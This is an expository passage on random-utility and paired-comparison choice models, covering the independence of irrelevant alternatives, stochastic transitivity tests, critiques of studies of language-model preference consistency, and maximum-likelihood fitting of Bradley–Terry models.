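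Yellott also gave a reason to expect Gumbel noise. Someone choosing one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk should be just as likely to choose coffee if there are ten identical servings of each. Among models with independent, identical noise, only the Gumbel model guarantees this. In terms of clocks, ten copies multiply every drink's rate by ten, so the ratios between them stay the same. With normal noise, the best of ten draws varies less than a single draw, so the noise has less effect on the choice. An 80% chance of choosing coffee over tea would rise to about 92% with ten cups of each.

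### The red bus and the blue bus

The same multiplication produces a wrong prediction when only one option has copies. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take the red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus with the same route and timetable. If she doesn't care about colour, she should still drive about half the time and take each bus about a quarter of the time. Bierlaire shows in *Nested logit models* that if travel times, and therefore mean utilities, are equal, multinomial logit gives all three options the same share, so the predicted probability of driving falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

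The economist Gérard Debreu made this objection in his 1960 review of Luce's book. His example was a Debussy quartet and two versions of the same Beethoven symphony with different conductors, while McFadden's was a pony and two bicycles.

Replacing the Gumbel noise with normal noise doesn't help. If three options have equal mean utilities and independent, identically distributed noise, each is chosen with probability 1/3 by symmetry. McFadden argued more broadly that no model can avoid the problem if its choice probabilities depend only on mean utilities and not on similarity. In such a model, the car can have a larger share than the red bus among all three options only if its mean utility is higher. The car should then also be chosen more often when only it and the red bus are available, but in the example that choice is split 50–50.

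Similarity can cause errors in paired data too. Suppose the blue bus now arrives a minute earlier, and the commuter takes it over the red bus 95% of the time but still splits evenly between the red bus and the car. Both Case V and the Bradley–Terry model then predict that she takes the blue bus over the car 95% of the time. A one-minute improvement would more plausibly raise that share only slightly above 50%. The error arises because a 95% share implies a large gap in utility in both models, whereas here it reflects a small gap between two options that are easy to compare.

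### Correlated noise, nests and elimination

One solution is to let the noise in the two buses' utilities be correlated, which brings back the correlation r that Thurstone set to zero in Case III. Hausman and Wise (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model with normal noise that allows such correlations.

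In the bus example, suppose all three options have equal mean utilities and dispersions, and only the buses' noise is correlated. The car's share rises from 33% when r is 0 to 38% at 0.5, 45% at 0.9, and 50% at 1. Correlation also corrects the paired example. With an r of 0.99 between the buses, a 95% preference for the blue bus over the red one implies that the blue bus beats the car only about 57% of the time.

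When the dispersions are equal, a correlation r that is the same for every pair, as in Thurstone's Case I, changes only the unit of the scale. To have any other effect, the correlation must be higher for some pairs than for others.

Unequal dispersions can have the same effect on choices as correlated noise. When r between the buses is 0.8 and all the dispersions are equal, the car gets 43% of choices. It also gets 43% when all the noise is independent, each bus has a dispersion of 1 and the car has a dispersion of 3. Once we adjust the unit of measurement, these two versions make the same predictions for any mean utilities. We therefore can't tell from choices among these three options whether the buses are alike or the car's appeal varies more.

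Correlated normal noise was also hard to compute with, because no simple formula gives the choice probabilities. McFadden wrote in 1976 that evaluating them took a lot of computation for four or five options and was impractical for more. His *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* described an alternative, nested logit, which keeps the logit formula but applies it to groups of similar options. Each group has a parameter λ, which runs from 1 when its members are unrelated to nearly 0 when they are interchangeable. Two equally good buses count as 2^λ buses. If λ is 1, they count as two and the car's share is 1/3. If λ is 0.5, they count as 1.41 and the car's share is 41%. As λ approaches 0, the car's share approaches 1/2.

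The analyst usually has to decide which options belong together, and the independence of irrelevant alternatives still holds within each group. Grouping also works poorly for options that form a sequence, such as departure times, because 8:10 resembles both 8:00 and 8:20. Small (1984) developed a related model for this case, with correlations between neighbouring options.

Amos Tversky's elimination by aspects (1972) instead describes a process of choice. Each option has weighted features, called aspects. The chooser picks an aspect with probability proportional to its weight, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option remains. The chooser ignores aspects that all the remaining options share. Suppose the car has one aspect, privacy, with a weight of 1. The buses share an aspect with a weight of 1, such as not having to drive, and each has its own colour with a weight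 of 0.05. The total weight is 2.1, so the chooser takes the car 1/2.1 of the time, or 48%. The colours mainly serve to decide between the buses after the car has been eliminated.

Elimination by aspects reduces to Luce's formula if no two options share an aspect. *On the equivalence between elimination-by-aspects and generalised extreme value models* compares elimination by aspects with the family of models that includes nested logit. The two approaches rest on different ideas about how people choose, but both can arrange the options in a tree, with similar options on the same branch.

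### When mean utility depends on the question

A third option can change the ratio between two options' shares through correlated noise, which leaves their mean utilities unchanged, or by changing how the chooser values them. Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested for changes in valuation in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* by asking twelve language models to choose between investments with stated returns and risks. Adding an asset that was strictly worse than another could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two to the other. Moving an option to a different position could also change how much a model valued it. The order of preference was relatively stable, so these shifts affected which option won mainly when the two were close.

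Correlated noise cannot explain these results in a language model's next-word probabilities. The usual rule for turning the model's internal scores into probabilities is mathematically equivalent to adding independent Gumbel noise to the scores, so the ratio between two answers' probabilities depends only on those answers' scores. If adding a third asset changes that ratio, it must have changed the scores. Here, a mean utility belongs to an option in a particular question, and an analyst who assigns the option one number is averaging over questions.

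### Any distribution over rankings

Block and Marschak's general random-utility model drops the assumptions about shape, dispersion and independence. It allows any probability distribution over complete rankings of the options. For each choice, the chooser draws a ranking from this distribution and takes the highest-ranked option on the menu. An option's share is therefore the total probability of the rankings that place it above everything else on the menu.

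Three options have six possible rankings. For the commuter, we can give a probability of 1/4 to each of the four rankings that keep the buses next to each other:

- car, red, blue
- car, blue, red
- red, blue, car
- blue, red, car

The car then has a 1/2 probability of being chosen, whether the alternative is one bus or both. Under the multinomial logit model with equal mean utilities, each of the six rankings has probability 1/6, so the car ranks between the two buses a third of the time. This makes no sense if the commuter regards the buses as interchangeable.

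Elimination by aspects also fits this general form, because we can imagine the chooser drawing a random order of all the aspects in advance, and each order determines a ranking of the options.

The general model still requires the same distribution of rankings to apply to every menu, so it can't describe cases where adding a third option changes how someone ranks the first two. It also has no mean utilities, and we can't infer from a distribution over rankings alone that A is three times as far above B as B is above C. The number of rankings also grows quickly, exceeding 3.6 million for ten options. McFadden noted that checking whether choice probabilities fit the model becomes intractable beyond a few options.

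### Mean utility as a function of attributes

McFadden's conditional logit instead keeps independent Gumbel noise and adds an assumption about where the mean utilities come from. Phoebe Cottingham's work on decisions about highway routes prompted him to write a program to estimate such models in 1965. He set out the theory in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a 1972 working paper that he published in 1974.

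Each option has measured attributes z1, z2 and so on, and its mean utility is a weighted sum of them:

v(i) = β1 z1(i) + β2 z2(i) + …

The analyst estimates the weights β instead of a separate mean utility for every option. Suppose each minute of travel lowers utility by 0.05 and each dollar lowers it by 0.20. A 40-minute bus trip for $2 has a mean utility of −2.40, and a 25-minute car trip for $6 has −2.45, so the traveller takes the bus 51% of the time. If a new bus lane cuts the bus trip to 30 minutes, the model predicts 63%.

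This lets researchers predict choices involving options that don't exist yet, as McFadden later did for a new rail system. The weights also give a rate of exchange between attributes. An extra minute lowers utility as much as an extra 25 cents, so this traveller values time at $15 an hour. Doubling the scale of the noise would halve both weights but leave the $15 unchanged, because the unit of utility cancels out of the ratio.

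Conditional logit still has the bus problem, since two buses with the same attributes get the same mean utility and independent noise. McFadden's survey describes a version in which the weights vary from person to person. In his example of the pony and the bicycles, some people strongly prefer animals and others strongly prefer machines. Someone who prefers the pony to one bicycle will almost certainly prefer it to a second that differs only in colour and trim. Differences in taste raise or lower the utility of both bicycles together, so their utilities are correlated because of their shared attributes. The analyst doesn't have to sort the options into groups by hand.

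## Patterns of choice that the models rule out

If someone picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, a random-utility model limits how rarely she can pick A over C. The more a model assumes about the noise, the tighter the limit. Researchers can therefore test a whole family of models by checking whether the observed shares stay within the family's limits, without choosing a link function or estimating mean utilities.

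### Transitivity for choices that vary

A preference is transitive if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Stochastic transitivity extends this idea to choice probabilities. Let p(AB) be the probability of choosing A over B, and suppose that p(AB) and p(BC) are both at least 1/2. Weak stochastic transitivity requires p(AC) to be at least 1/2. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires p(AC) to be at least the smaller of p(AB) and p(BC), and strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the larger.

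The strong condition implies the moderate one, which implies the weak one. If the weak condition fails, the choices contain a majority cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

The triangle inequality limits the same three probabilities in another way:

p(AB) + p(BC) − p(AC) ≤ 1.

It must hold for any three options in any order, whether or not the probabilities exceed 1/2.

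| Condition | Lowest p(AC) it allows | If p(AB) = 80% and p(BC) = 60% | Noise that guarantees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle inequality | p(AB) + p(BC) − 1 | 40% | Any noise that doesn't depend on the menu |
| Weak | 1/2 | 50% | Jointly normal |
| Moderate | The smaller of p(AB) and p(BC) | 60% | Jointly normal |
| Strong | The larger of p(AB) and p(BC) | 80% | Independent and identically distributed |

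Case V is stricter than any of these conditions. It fixes the link function, so it predicts a single value for p(AC), which for these shares is the 86% calculated earlier.

Biologists use the same classification for animals. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* applies it to worms choosing between odours. To allow for measurement error, the researchers simulated the results for each set of three odours 10,000 times and recorded how often the simulations met each condition.

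### Which noise guarantees which condition

Independent, identically distributed noise guarantees strong stochastic transitivity. The same link function F, with F(0) = 1/2, then converts the gap in mean utility into a choice probability for every pair. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, neither gap is negative. The gap between A and C is the sum of these two gaps, so it is at least as large as either of them. The probability that A beats C is therefore at least as high as both p(AB) and p(BC). The argument holds for any shape of the noise distribution, so it covers both Case V and the Bradley–Terry model.

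Thurstone's full law also allows unequal dispersions and correlated noise. It guarantees only the moderate condition, as long as the noise is jointly normal. Let s(AB) be the standard deviation of U(A) − U(B). It behaves like a distance, because U(A) − U(C) is the sum of U(A) − U(B) and U(B) − U(C), and the standard deviation of a sum never exceeds the sum of the standard deviations. Let d(AB) be the gap in mean utility. The normal curve turns the ratio d(AB)/s(AB) into p(AB). If m is the smaller of the ratios for A–B and B–C, and neither is negative, then:

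1. d(AB) ≥ m × s(AB) and d(BC) ≥ m × s(BC).
2. Adding these gives d(AC) ≥ m × [s(AB) + s(BC)] ≥ m × s(AC).
3. The ratio for A–C is therefore at least m, so p(AC) is at least the smaller of p(AB) and p(BC).

Strong stochastic transitivity can fail when the options' utilities have different dispersions. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 1.1, 1 and 0 and dispersions of 3, 0.1 and 0.1, with independent normal noise. A beats B with probability of only 0.51, because A's lead is small compared with the variation in its utility. B beats C with probability 1.00 to two decimal places, and A beats C with probability 0.64. The strong condition would require A to beat C with probability at least 1.00, to the same precision, while the moderate condition requires at least 0.51. The chooser still has a single ordering of mean utilities, with A above B and B above C.

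Similarity between options has the same effect. In the earlier example, the commuter chooses the slightly faster blue bus over the red bus 95% of the time, but she is barely more likely to choose the blue bus over the car than to choose the red bus over the car. Her choices therefore fail the strong condition but meet the moderate one.

Without normality, even independent noise can produce a majority cycle. Suppose options A, B and C have independent utilities. A's is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, B's is equally likely to be 1, 6 or 8, and C's is equally likely to be 3, 5 or 7. All three means are 5, but the shape of the noise differs from option to option. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine possible combinations.

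### What the general model still forbids

Block and Marschak's general model, in which the chooser draws a complete ranking from some distribution, allows majority cycles too. Suppose she draws each of these rankings a third of the time:

- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

Suppose a person is equally likely to use each of three rankings, listed from best to worst: ABC, BCA and CAB. She then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 2/3. These choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, although every ranking she uses is transitive. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in 1785, with one person's changing rankings in place of the voters.

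The triangle inequality still holds, because C can rank above A only if B ranks above A or C ranks above B. The probability of choosing C over A therefore can't exceed the sum of the probabilities of choosing B over A and C over B. In the example, that sum is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, which is exactly the probability of choosing C over A. If C beat A any more often, no distribution over rankings could explain the choices.

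Meeting the weak condition doesn't guarantee the triangle inequality either. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A and C are each chosen half the time when paired, there is no majority cycle. But p(AB) + p(BC) − p(AC) is 1.3, so the general model can't produce these probabilities. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* makes the same point about the two conditions and notes that the triangle inequalities describe the general model completely for up to five options.

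Choices among six options can satisfy every triangle inequality and still be impossible under the general model. Suppose the options are A1, A2, A3, B1, B2 and B3, and the chooser splits evenly between any two As, between any two Bs, and between an A and the B with the same number. She always picks a B over an A with a different number. These choices satisfy the triangle inequalities for every set of three options. However, no ranking she uses can put both A1 above B1 and A2 above B2. Since she always picks B1 over A2 and B2 over A1, that ranking would have to put A1 above B1, B1 above A2, A2 above B2, and B2 above A1, which is a cycle. The same holds for any two numbers, so each ranking can put at most one A above the B with the same number. The probabilities of choosing A1 over B1, A2 over B2 and A3 over B3 can therefore add up to at most 1, but here they add up to 1.5.

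### Tversky's gambles

Amos Tversky reported the best-known experiment on majority cycles in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles, a to e. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 for gamble a to 11/24 for gamble e, in steps of 1/24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00, in steps of 25 cents. The average payout rose from $1.46 to $1.83. Participants saw each chance of winning as the shaded part of a wheel, without a number.

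Tversky expected people comparing neighbouring gambles to ignore the chances of winning, because the shaded areas that showed them looked almost the same, and to choose the larger prize. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, and d to e. But when comparing a with e, they would notice the difference in the chances and might choose e, completing a cycle.

Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and selected eight who seemed prone to this pattern, so his results don't show how common it is. Each student chose between every pair 20 times. He reported that most of them violated weak stochastic transitivity in the direction he had predicted.

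Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 and found a statistically significant violation for only one of the eight participants. Twenty choices per pair leave a lot of uncertainty. If someone picks e over a in 12 of 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true probability runs from about 36% to 81%, so they might actually prefer a. With ten pairs, one or two can easily fall on the wrong side of 50% by chance.

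Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) raised a more basic objection in *Transitivity of preferences*. They argued that a violation of weak stochastic transitivity doesn't imply that a person ever has an intransitive preference, as the example of the three rankings shows. They tested the general model instead, and found that data from many of the studies designed to produce intransitive choices, including Tversky's, were consistent with it. They then collected new data from 18 people, who chose 20 times between every pair in each of three sets of five gambles. One set was Tversky's, with prizes changed to $22.40 to $28 to adjust for inflation. The new choices were also generally consistent with transitive rankings.

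The general model can accommodate a very strong version of Tversky's pattern. Suppose someone uses each of these rankings a quarter of the time:

- b, c, d, e, a
- c, d, e, a, b
- d, e, a, b, c
- e, a, b, c, d

She picks a over b 75% of the time, and likewise b over c, c over d, and d over e, yet she always picks e over a. Each of her rankings reverses one of the four neighbouring pairs, which is enough to put e above a. Tversky's explanation, in which people switch from comparing prizes to comparing chances, could produce the same choice shares. The reanalysis therefore removes the need to assume intransitive preferences without establishing that the participants' preferences were transitive.

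Choices can still violate the general model, and in one sense it is harder to satisfy than weak stochastic transitivity. If we drew the probabilities for three pairs at random between 0 and 1, they would satisfy the triangle inequalities two thirds of the time and weak stochastic transitivity three quarters of the time. *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* (Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter, 2015), a commentary on brain research of the same name, used both conditions to reclassify participants. The original researchers had scored them on an "index of intransitivity" that was not based on a model of choice.

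The two kinds of test can also distinguish changeable preferences from intransitive ones. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* tested the triangle inequalities on people with damage to part of the frontal lobe. Participants chose 15 times between each pair of five items. The patients' choices varied but fitted transitive rankings.

In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) questioned how Regenwetter and colleagues treated variation in choices. Their approach assumes that a decision maker draws a new preference for each choice. In Birnbaum's alternative, the decision maker keeps the same preferences throughout a block of trials but makes occasional errors, and her preferences may change between blocks.

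In the three-ranking example, a chooser who keeps one ranking for a whole block never makes cyclic choices within it, apart from errors. If she draws a new ranking for every choice, her answers to the three pairs form a cycle in one direction with probability 8/27 and in the other with probability 1/27, so a third of blocks contain a cycle. The shares for each pair are 2/3 in both cases, so a researcher who records only the shares cannot tell the two accounts apart.

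### Looking for cycles across many options

Fifty options contain 19,600 sets of three. Some will violate a condition by chance, so a researcher needs to know whether the violations are larger or more common than sampling error would produce. A traditional approach, due to Kendall and Smith, is to count the majority cycles.

Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, analyze comparisons that have a size as well as a winner, such as the margin of victory in a match. If each team has a fixed strength, average margins should add up, so if A beats B by 3 points on average and B beats C by 4, A should beat C by 7. Singh and Davidov split any set of average margins into a part that adds up in this way and a cyclic part that doesn't.

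Margins can have a cyclic part without forming a majority cycle. Suppose the part that adds up gives A a margin of 1 over B, B a margin of 1 over C, and A a margin of 2 over C. Now add a cyclic part that increases the margins of A over B, B over C, and C over A by β each. If β is 0.4, the margins are 1.4, 1.4 and 1.6, and strong stochastic transitivity still holds. If β is 1, A beats C by only 1 while the other two margins are 2, so only weak stochastic transitivity holds. C doesn't beat A on average until β exceeds 2.

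Counting cycles therefore misses much of the evidence. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) estimate the item strengths that best fit the data, then test whether the sum of squared errors is larger than chance would produce. In one simulation with 30 items and ten comparisons per pair, their test detected a cyclic component 82% of the time, while counting majority cycles detected it 8% of the time.

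Singh and Davidov rejected a model with fixed team strengths in all nine National Basketball Association seasons they tested, though the evidence was much weaker for 2023–24 than for the others. For the English Premier League's 2022–23 season, their preferred model included a cycle in which Aston Villa was favored over Brighton, Brighton over West Ham, and West Ham over Aston Villa. Each pair of teams met only twice, so this cycle is uncertain. Singh and Davidov acknowledge that a fixed-strength model can also fail because strengths change over time.

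Their requirement that margins add up is stricter than strong stochastic transitivity, and they only sketch how to extend the method to choices without margins.

### Seven language models and four sets of questions

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, adapted the idea to language models' choices. They objected to the usual practice of fitting a single ordering and treating every inconsistency as noise around it. Mazeika and colleagues had done this in a 2025 study of language-model values.

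The study tested seven open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. It used four sets of 50 items. Two sets had questions with correct answers: which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. For the other two, the questions were which joke is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should kill. The people came from the Moral Machine, a large online survey about dilemmas for self-driving cars.

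Each language model compared all 1,225 pairs in a set, with four wordings of the instructions and both orders of each pair. The researchers sampled each combination several times. They labelled the items with random letters, required the model to choose one from each pair, and discarded answers that contained neither label.

Their test of strong stochastic transitivity has three steps:

1. Calculate each item's Borda count, which is its average share of wins against all the other items, and rank the items by it.
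2. For every three items A, B and C in that order, measure how far p(AC) falls short of the larger of p(AB) and p(BC), counting zero if there is no shortfall. The average is the deficit.
3. Fit a curve that never falls as the difference in Borda counts rises, and use it as the link function to simulate 1,000 datasets with the same number of answers per pair. Compare the observed deficit with the simulated ones.

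The observed deficit was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly all cases. To check whether wording or order was responsible, Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The excess remained, but its size varied widely, and a test with enough answers can detect a violation too small to matter. The median excess was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 on the Moral Machine and only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 on the cities.

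Some of the excess could come from the letters. According to the pseudocode, the researchers drew two letters for each pair, and each item kept its letter across all wordings and both orders. A language model that favours the letter A over the letter Q would favour the same item in every comparison of that pair, which could create a violation even if the model had a single preference ordering of the items. Repeating the test for each wording and order doesn't remove this problem.

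The Borda count is also an imperfect substitute for mean utility. Suppose 50 items follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with two items at 8 and 4 and the rest spread evenly between −1 and 1. The top two both beat nearly everything else, so their Borda counts differ by only about 0.04, yet the top one wins 98% of the comparisons between them. Two items near the middle with the same Borda difference split about 54–46, so no single curve relating Borda differences to choice probabilities can fit both pairs. Chawla and colleagues justify the substitution for mean utilities that are close together, so small excesses are weak evidence when the items are far apart.

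### What the test can exclude

Chawla and colleagues write that all random-utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This is true under their definition, which covers only independent, identically distributed noise, but not for random-utility models in general. Thurstone's Case III, which gives each option its own dispersion, can violate it. Their claim that no single utility, "however noisy", can explain the choices therefore goes too far. The test can reject a single ordering with the same noise for every item, but not one with unequal dispersions.

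The shares alone cannot always distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a language model uses the ranking A, B, C 60% of the time and B, C, A the other 40%. It then chooses A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C every time. A single ordering with mean utilities of 1.76, 1 and 0.99 for A, B and C, and dispersions of 3, 0.001 and 0.001, gives the same three percentages.

Majority cycles would be stronger evidence against a single ordering, because jointly normal noise can't produce them, even when dispersions are unequal. Chawla and colleagues give one example, in which GPT-OSS chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. But this is one example out of 19,600 sets of three, and its majorities could be sampling error. A researcher would have to show that such cycles are more common than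 chance would produce.

### Fitting several orderings

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model's answers combine several orderings, each consistent in itself. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models. On each question, the language model draws ordering k with probability π(k) and then chooses i over j with probability

α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + exp(−(v(k,i) − v(k,j)))).

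Here v(k,i) is the mean utility of item i in ordering k, and α(k) is the probability of choosing by a coin flip instead. This is still a random-utility model in the general sense, because the chooser draws an ordering and then some noise, which together determine a ranking. The resulting probabilities must therefore satisfy the triangle inequality. If the mixture is correct, the data refute a common link function for all pairs but do not refute random utility.

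The researchers used the weights to calculate an effective number of orderings for each fit. Two equally common orderings count as 2, while a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4. On the Moral Machine, the effective number ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1. The largest values should be read with caution because the method recovered the true orderings less well in simulations with five orderings. Four of the fits also showed signs that the estimation had not converged.

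The half-life results suggest that several orderings are not the whole explanation. This table compares six of the language models and gives the median excess deficit from the tests that held wording and order fixed.

| Language model | Excess deficit, percentage points | Effective number of orderings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.9 | 1.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.1 | 4.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.1 | 1.00 |
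| Gemma 3 12B | 4.1 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5.5 | 4.48 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 7.7 | 1.00 |

OLMo 3 had the largest excess of violations, but its fitted mixture had only one ordering. A single Bradley–Terry ordering always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so it can't explain the violations. Either the fit missed some orderings or the violations have another cause, such as unequal dispersions or a preference for certain letters.

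The orderings are easier to interpret on the Moral Machine. The human answers split into three orderings. The most common, with a weight of 59%, favored children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favored doctors and executives over them, and a minor one made up the remaining 15%. Gemma 4's single ordering resembled the most common human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3's orderings matched neither of the two main human ones. Such differences can be lost in averages. Chawla and colleagues found pairs of language models with similar overall rankings but conflicting component orderings.

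They also tested whether the mixture predicts new comparisons. They divided the pairs into five groups, hid the answers for one group at a time, and predicted that group's shares from the other four. The mixture matched or beat a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases, with or without coin flips added to the single model. The improvement was largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine and small or absent for jokes and cities, even though the mixture had included more than one ordering for most language models in those sets too.

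The improvement over a single ordering with equal noise is evidence that that model leaves something out. But the comparison didn't include Case III, which has one ordering and a separate dispersion for each item, so we don't know whether several orderings would predict better than Case III. For 50 items, Case III would need 98 free parameters, compared with 49 for the Bradley–Terry model and 254 for the five-part mixture.

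Denver illustrates the difference. DeepSeek-R1 ranked it third among the 50 cities in two of its fitted orderings, with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the most common ordering. Its true rank is 19th. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. Thurstone might have called it a large discriminal dispersion, since DeepSeek-R1's impression of Denver's size varies a great deal from one answer to the next. (How often DeepSeek-R1 violated strong transitivity on the cities is less clear, because the paper gives an average rate of 5.7% in one place and 42% in another.)

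A researcher could distinguish the two accounts by looking at Denver's results against cities of different sizes. If DeepSeek-R1 places Denver near the top in some comparisons and near the bottom in the rest, Denver should win about the same share of comparisons against every city in between. If its impressions of Denver instead follow one wide normal curve, Denver's share should rise steadily as the other city gets smaller.

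Chawla and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their method, which can't separate multiple orderings from noise correlated across comparisons. They also have no independent check on the orderings and suggest looking for one in the language models' written reasoning or internal activity. They use "preference" only to mean that the choices look as if they came from an ordering, and make no claim about the mechanism that produces the choices.

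## Fitting a model to binary choices

Suppose someone compares each pair of three options, A, B and C, ten times. They choose A over B 8 times, B over C 7 times, and A over C 9 times. To fit a random-utility model, we find the mean utilities that best reproduce these 30 answers. Thurstone and his successors did this with a table of the normal curve and some averaging. Most researchers now use maximum likelihood, which takes more calculation but handles lopsided results and missing pairs better.

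### Averaging normal deviates

The older method assumes Case V and converts each share into a normal deviate, the x in Thurstone's equations. Here the shares of 80%, 70% and 90% become 0.84, 0.52 and 1.28. Each deviate estimates the gap between two mean utilities, measured in standard deviations of the difference between their noise terms. Multiplying by 1.41 expresses the gap in dispersions.

The three estimates don't quite agree. Before rounding, the gaps from A to B and from B to C add up to 1.37, but the direct comparison of A with C gives 1.28. The usual solution is to average each option's deviates against all the options, counting its comparison with itself as zero.

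| Option | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.84 | 1.28 | 0.71 |
| B | −0.84 | 0 | 0.52 | −0.11 |
| C | −1.28 | −0.52 | 0 | −0.60 |

Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons*, showed that these averages are the least-squares solution, meaning that no other values give a smaller sum of squared differences between the fitted gaps and the deviates. In this example, the method moves each gap by about 0.03, a third of the disagreement. The fitted gaps are 0.81, 0.50 and 1.31, which predict that A beats B 79.2% of the time, B beats C 69.0%, and A beats C 90.5%.

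The method fails if one option wins every comparison in a pair. The normal curve has no upper limit, so a share of 100% corresponds to an infinite deviate, which makes any average that includes it infinite too. If A had beaten C ten times out of ten, we could replace 100% with a slightly lower share, but the fitted gap between A and C would depend on the share we chose. It would be 1.55 with 95% and 2.01 with 99%. Mosteller described the usual remedy of leaving out all deviates beyond about 2.0, but this discards the results that show the largest gaps.

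Shares near 100% cause a milder version of the same problem. Thurstone pointed out that shares of 99% and 55% are not equally reliable measures of distance. With 100 comparisons per pair, the standard error of the deviate is about 0.37 for a share of 99% but only 0.13 for a share of 55%. Simple averaging gives both the same weight. Thurstone proposed a weighting formula, but Mosteller considered calculations that allowed for these differences "unmercifully extensive". He also thought it more reasonable to match the observed shares than their deviates, but when he tried this, the results differed too little to be worth pursuing.

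### The likelihood

Maximum likelihood works with the answers directly. The likelihood is the probability of getting the observed answers if the mean utilities had particular values, and the method picks the values that make it as large as possible. If the answers are independent, we can multiply their probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

L = 8 log F(v(A) − v(B)) + 2 log F(v(B) − v(A))
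  + 7 log F(v(B) − v(C)) + 3 log F(v(C) − v(B))
  + 9 log F(v(A) − v(C)) + 1 log F(v(C) − v(A))

F is the normal curve for the Thurstone model and the logistic curve for the Bradley–Terry model. A perfect record between two options no longer needs special treatment. If A had beaten C ten times out of ten, the logistic estimate of the gap between them would be finite, at 2.9, with a predicted share of 95% for A, because A lost to B twice and B lost to C three times. Without such a chain of losses, estimates can still be infinite.

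With C set to zero, the logistic estimates for the original data are 2.22 for A and 0.84 for B. To compare them with Mosteller's values, we divide all three estimates by 1.7, which brings the logistic and normal curves close together, and shift the results so that they average zero. This gives 0.70, −0.11 and −0.60, almost exactly the same as Mosteller's values. The predicted shares are also similar.

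| Pair | Observed | Averaged deviates | Normal likelihood | Logistic likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 79.2% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| B over C | 70% | 69.0% | 69.2% | 69.8% |
| A over C | 90% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.2% |

The Bradley–Terry log-likelihood is concave in the mean utilities, so it has no separate local peaks. Each term has the form log F(x), where x is the difference between two mean utilities. The slope of log F(x) is 1 − F(x), which falls from 1 towards 0 as x rises, so the term is concave in x. Because x is a difference between utilities, the term is also concave in the utilities, and so is the sum of all the terms. Any hill-climbing method will therefore approach the same maximum, if there is one. The same is true for the normal link, because the logarithm of the normal cumulative distribution function is also concave.

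The logistic likelihood is highest when each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A won 17 of its 20 comparisons, and the fitted model predicts 7.98 wins over B and 9.02 over C, for a total of 17. The estimates therefore depend only on how often each pair met and how many times each option won in total, not on which opponents it beat.

### Climbing to the maximum

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a simple way to find this maximum in 1929. It uses the weights w(i) = exp(v(i)) and repeats one step:

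new w(i) = w(i) × (actual wins of i) / (predicted wins of i)

If all the weights start at 1, the model predicts that A wins 10 of its 20 comparisons. A actually won 17, so its weight becomes 1.7. We then recalculate the predictions, update B and C in the same way, and start again with A.

Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explained why this works. The log-likelihood is hard to maximize directly because the term −log(w(i) + w(j)) ties two weights together. Hunter replaces this term with a straight line that touches it at the current estimate and lies below it everywhere else. The simplified function is easy to maximize because each weight can be treated separately. It never exceeds the true log-likelihood and equals it at the current estimate, so a step that raises the simplified function also raises the true one. Hunter also extended the method to models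 with ties and models with a home-team advantage.

Zermelo's method can be slow. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the same equation to get a different step. In effect, it multiplies each weight by a ratio of wins to losses. Each result counts in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the opposite result, so surprising results count for more. When all the weights are equal, A's 17 wins and 3 losses multiply its weight by 17/3, or about 5.7, in one step.

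In the final solution, A's weight is 9.2 times C's. Starting from equal weights and updating one option at a time, Zermelo's method reaches a ratio of 3.7 after one pass through the options and 7.0 after three. Newman's method reaches 7.5 after one pass and 9.1 after three. Newman also tested both methods on simulated tournaments with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, where Zermelo's method took about 1,270 passes on average to converge and Newman's took 12. On five real datasets, Newman's method was 3 to 41 times faster.

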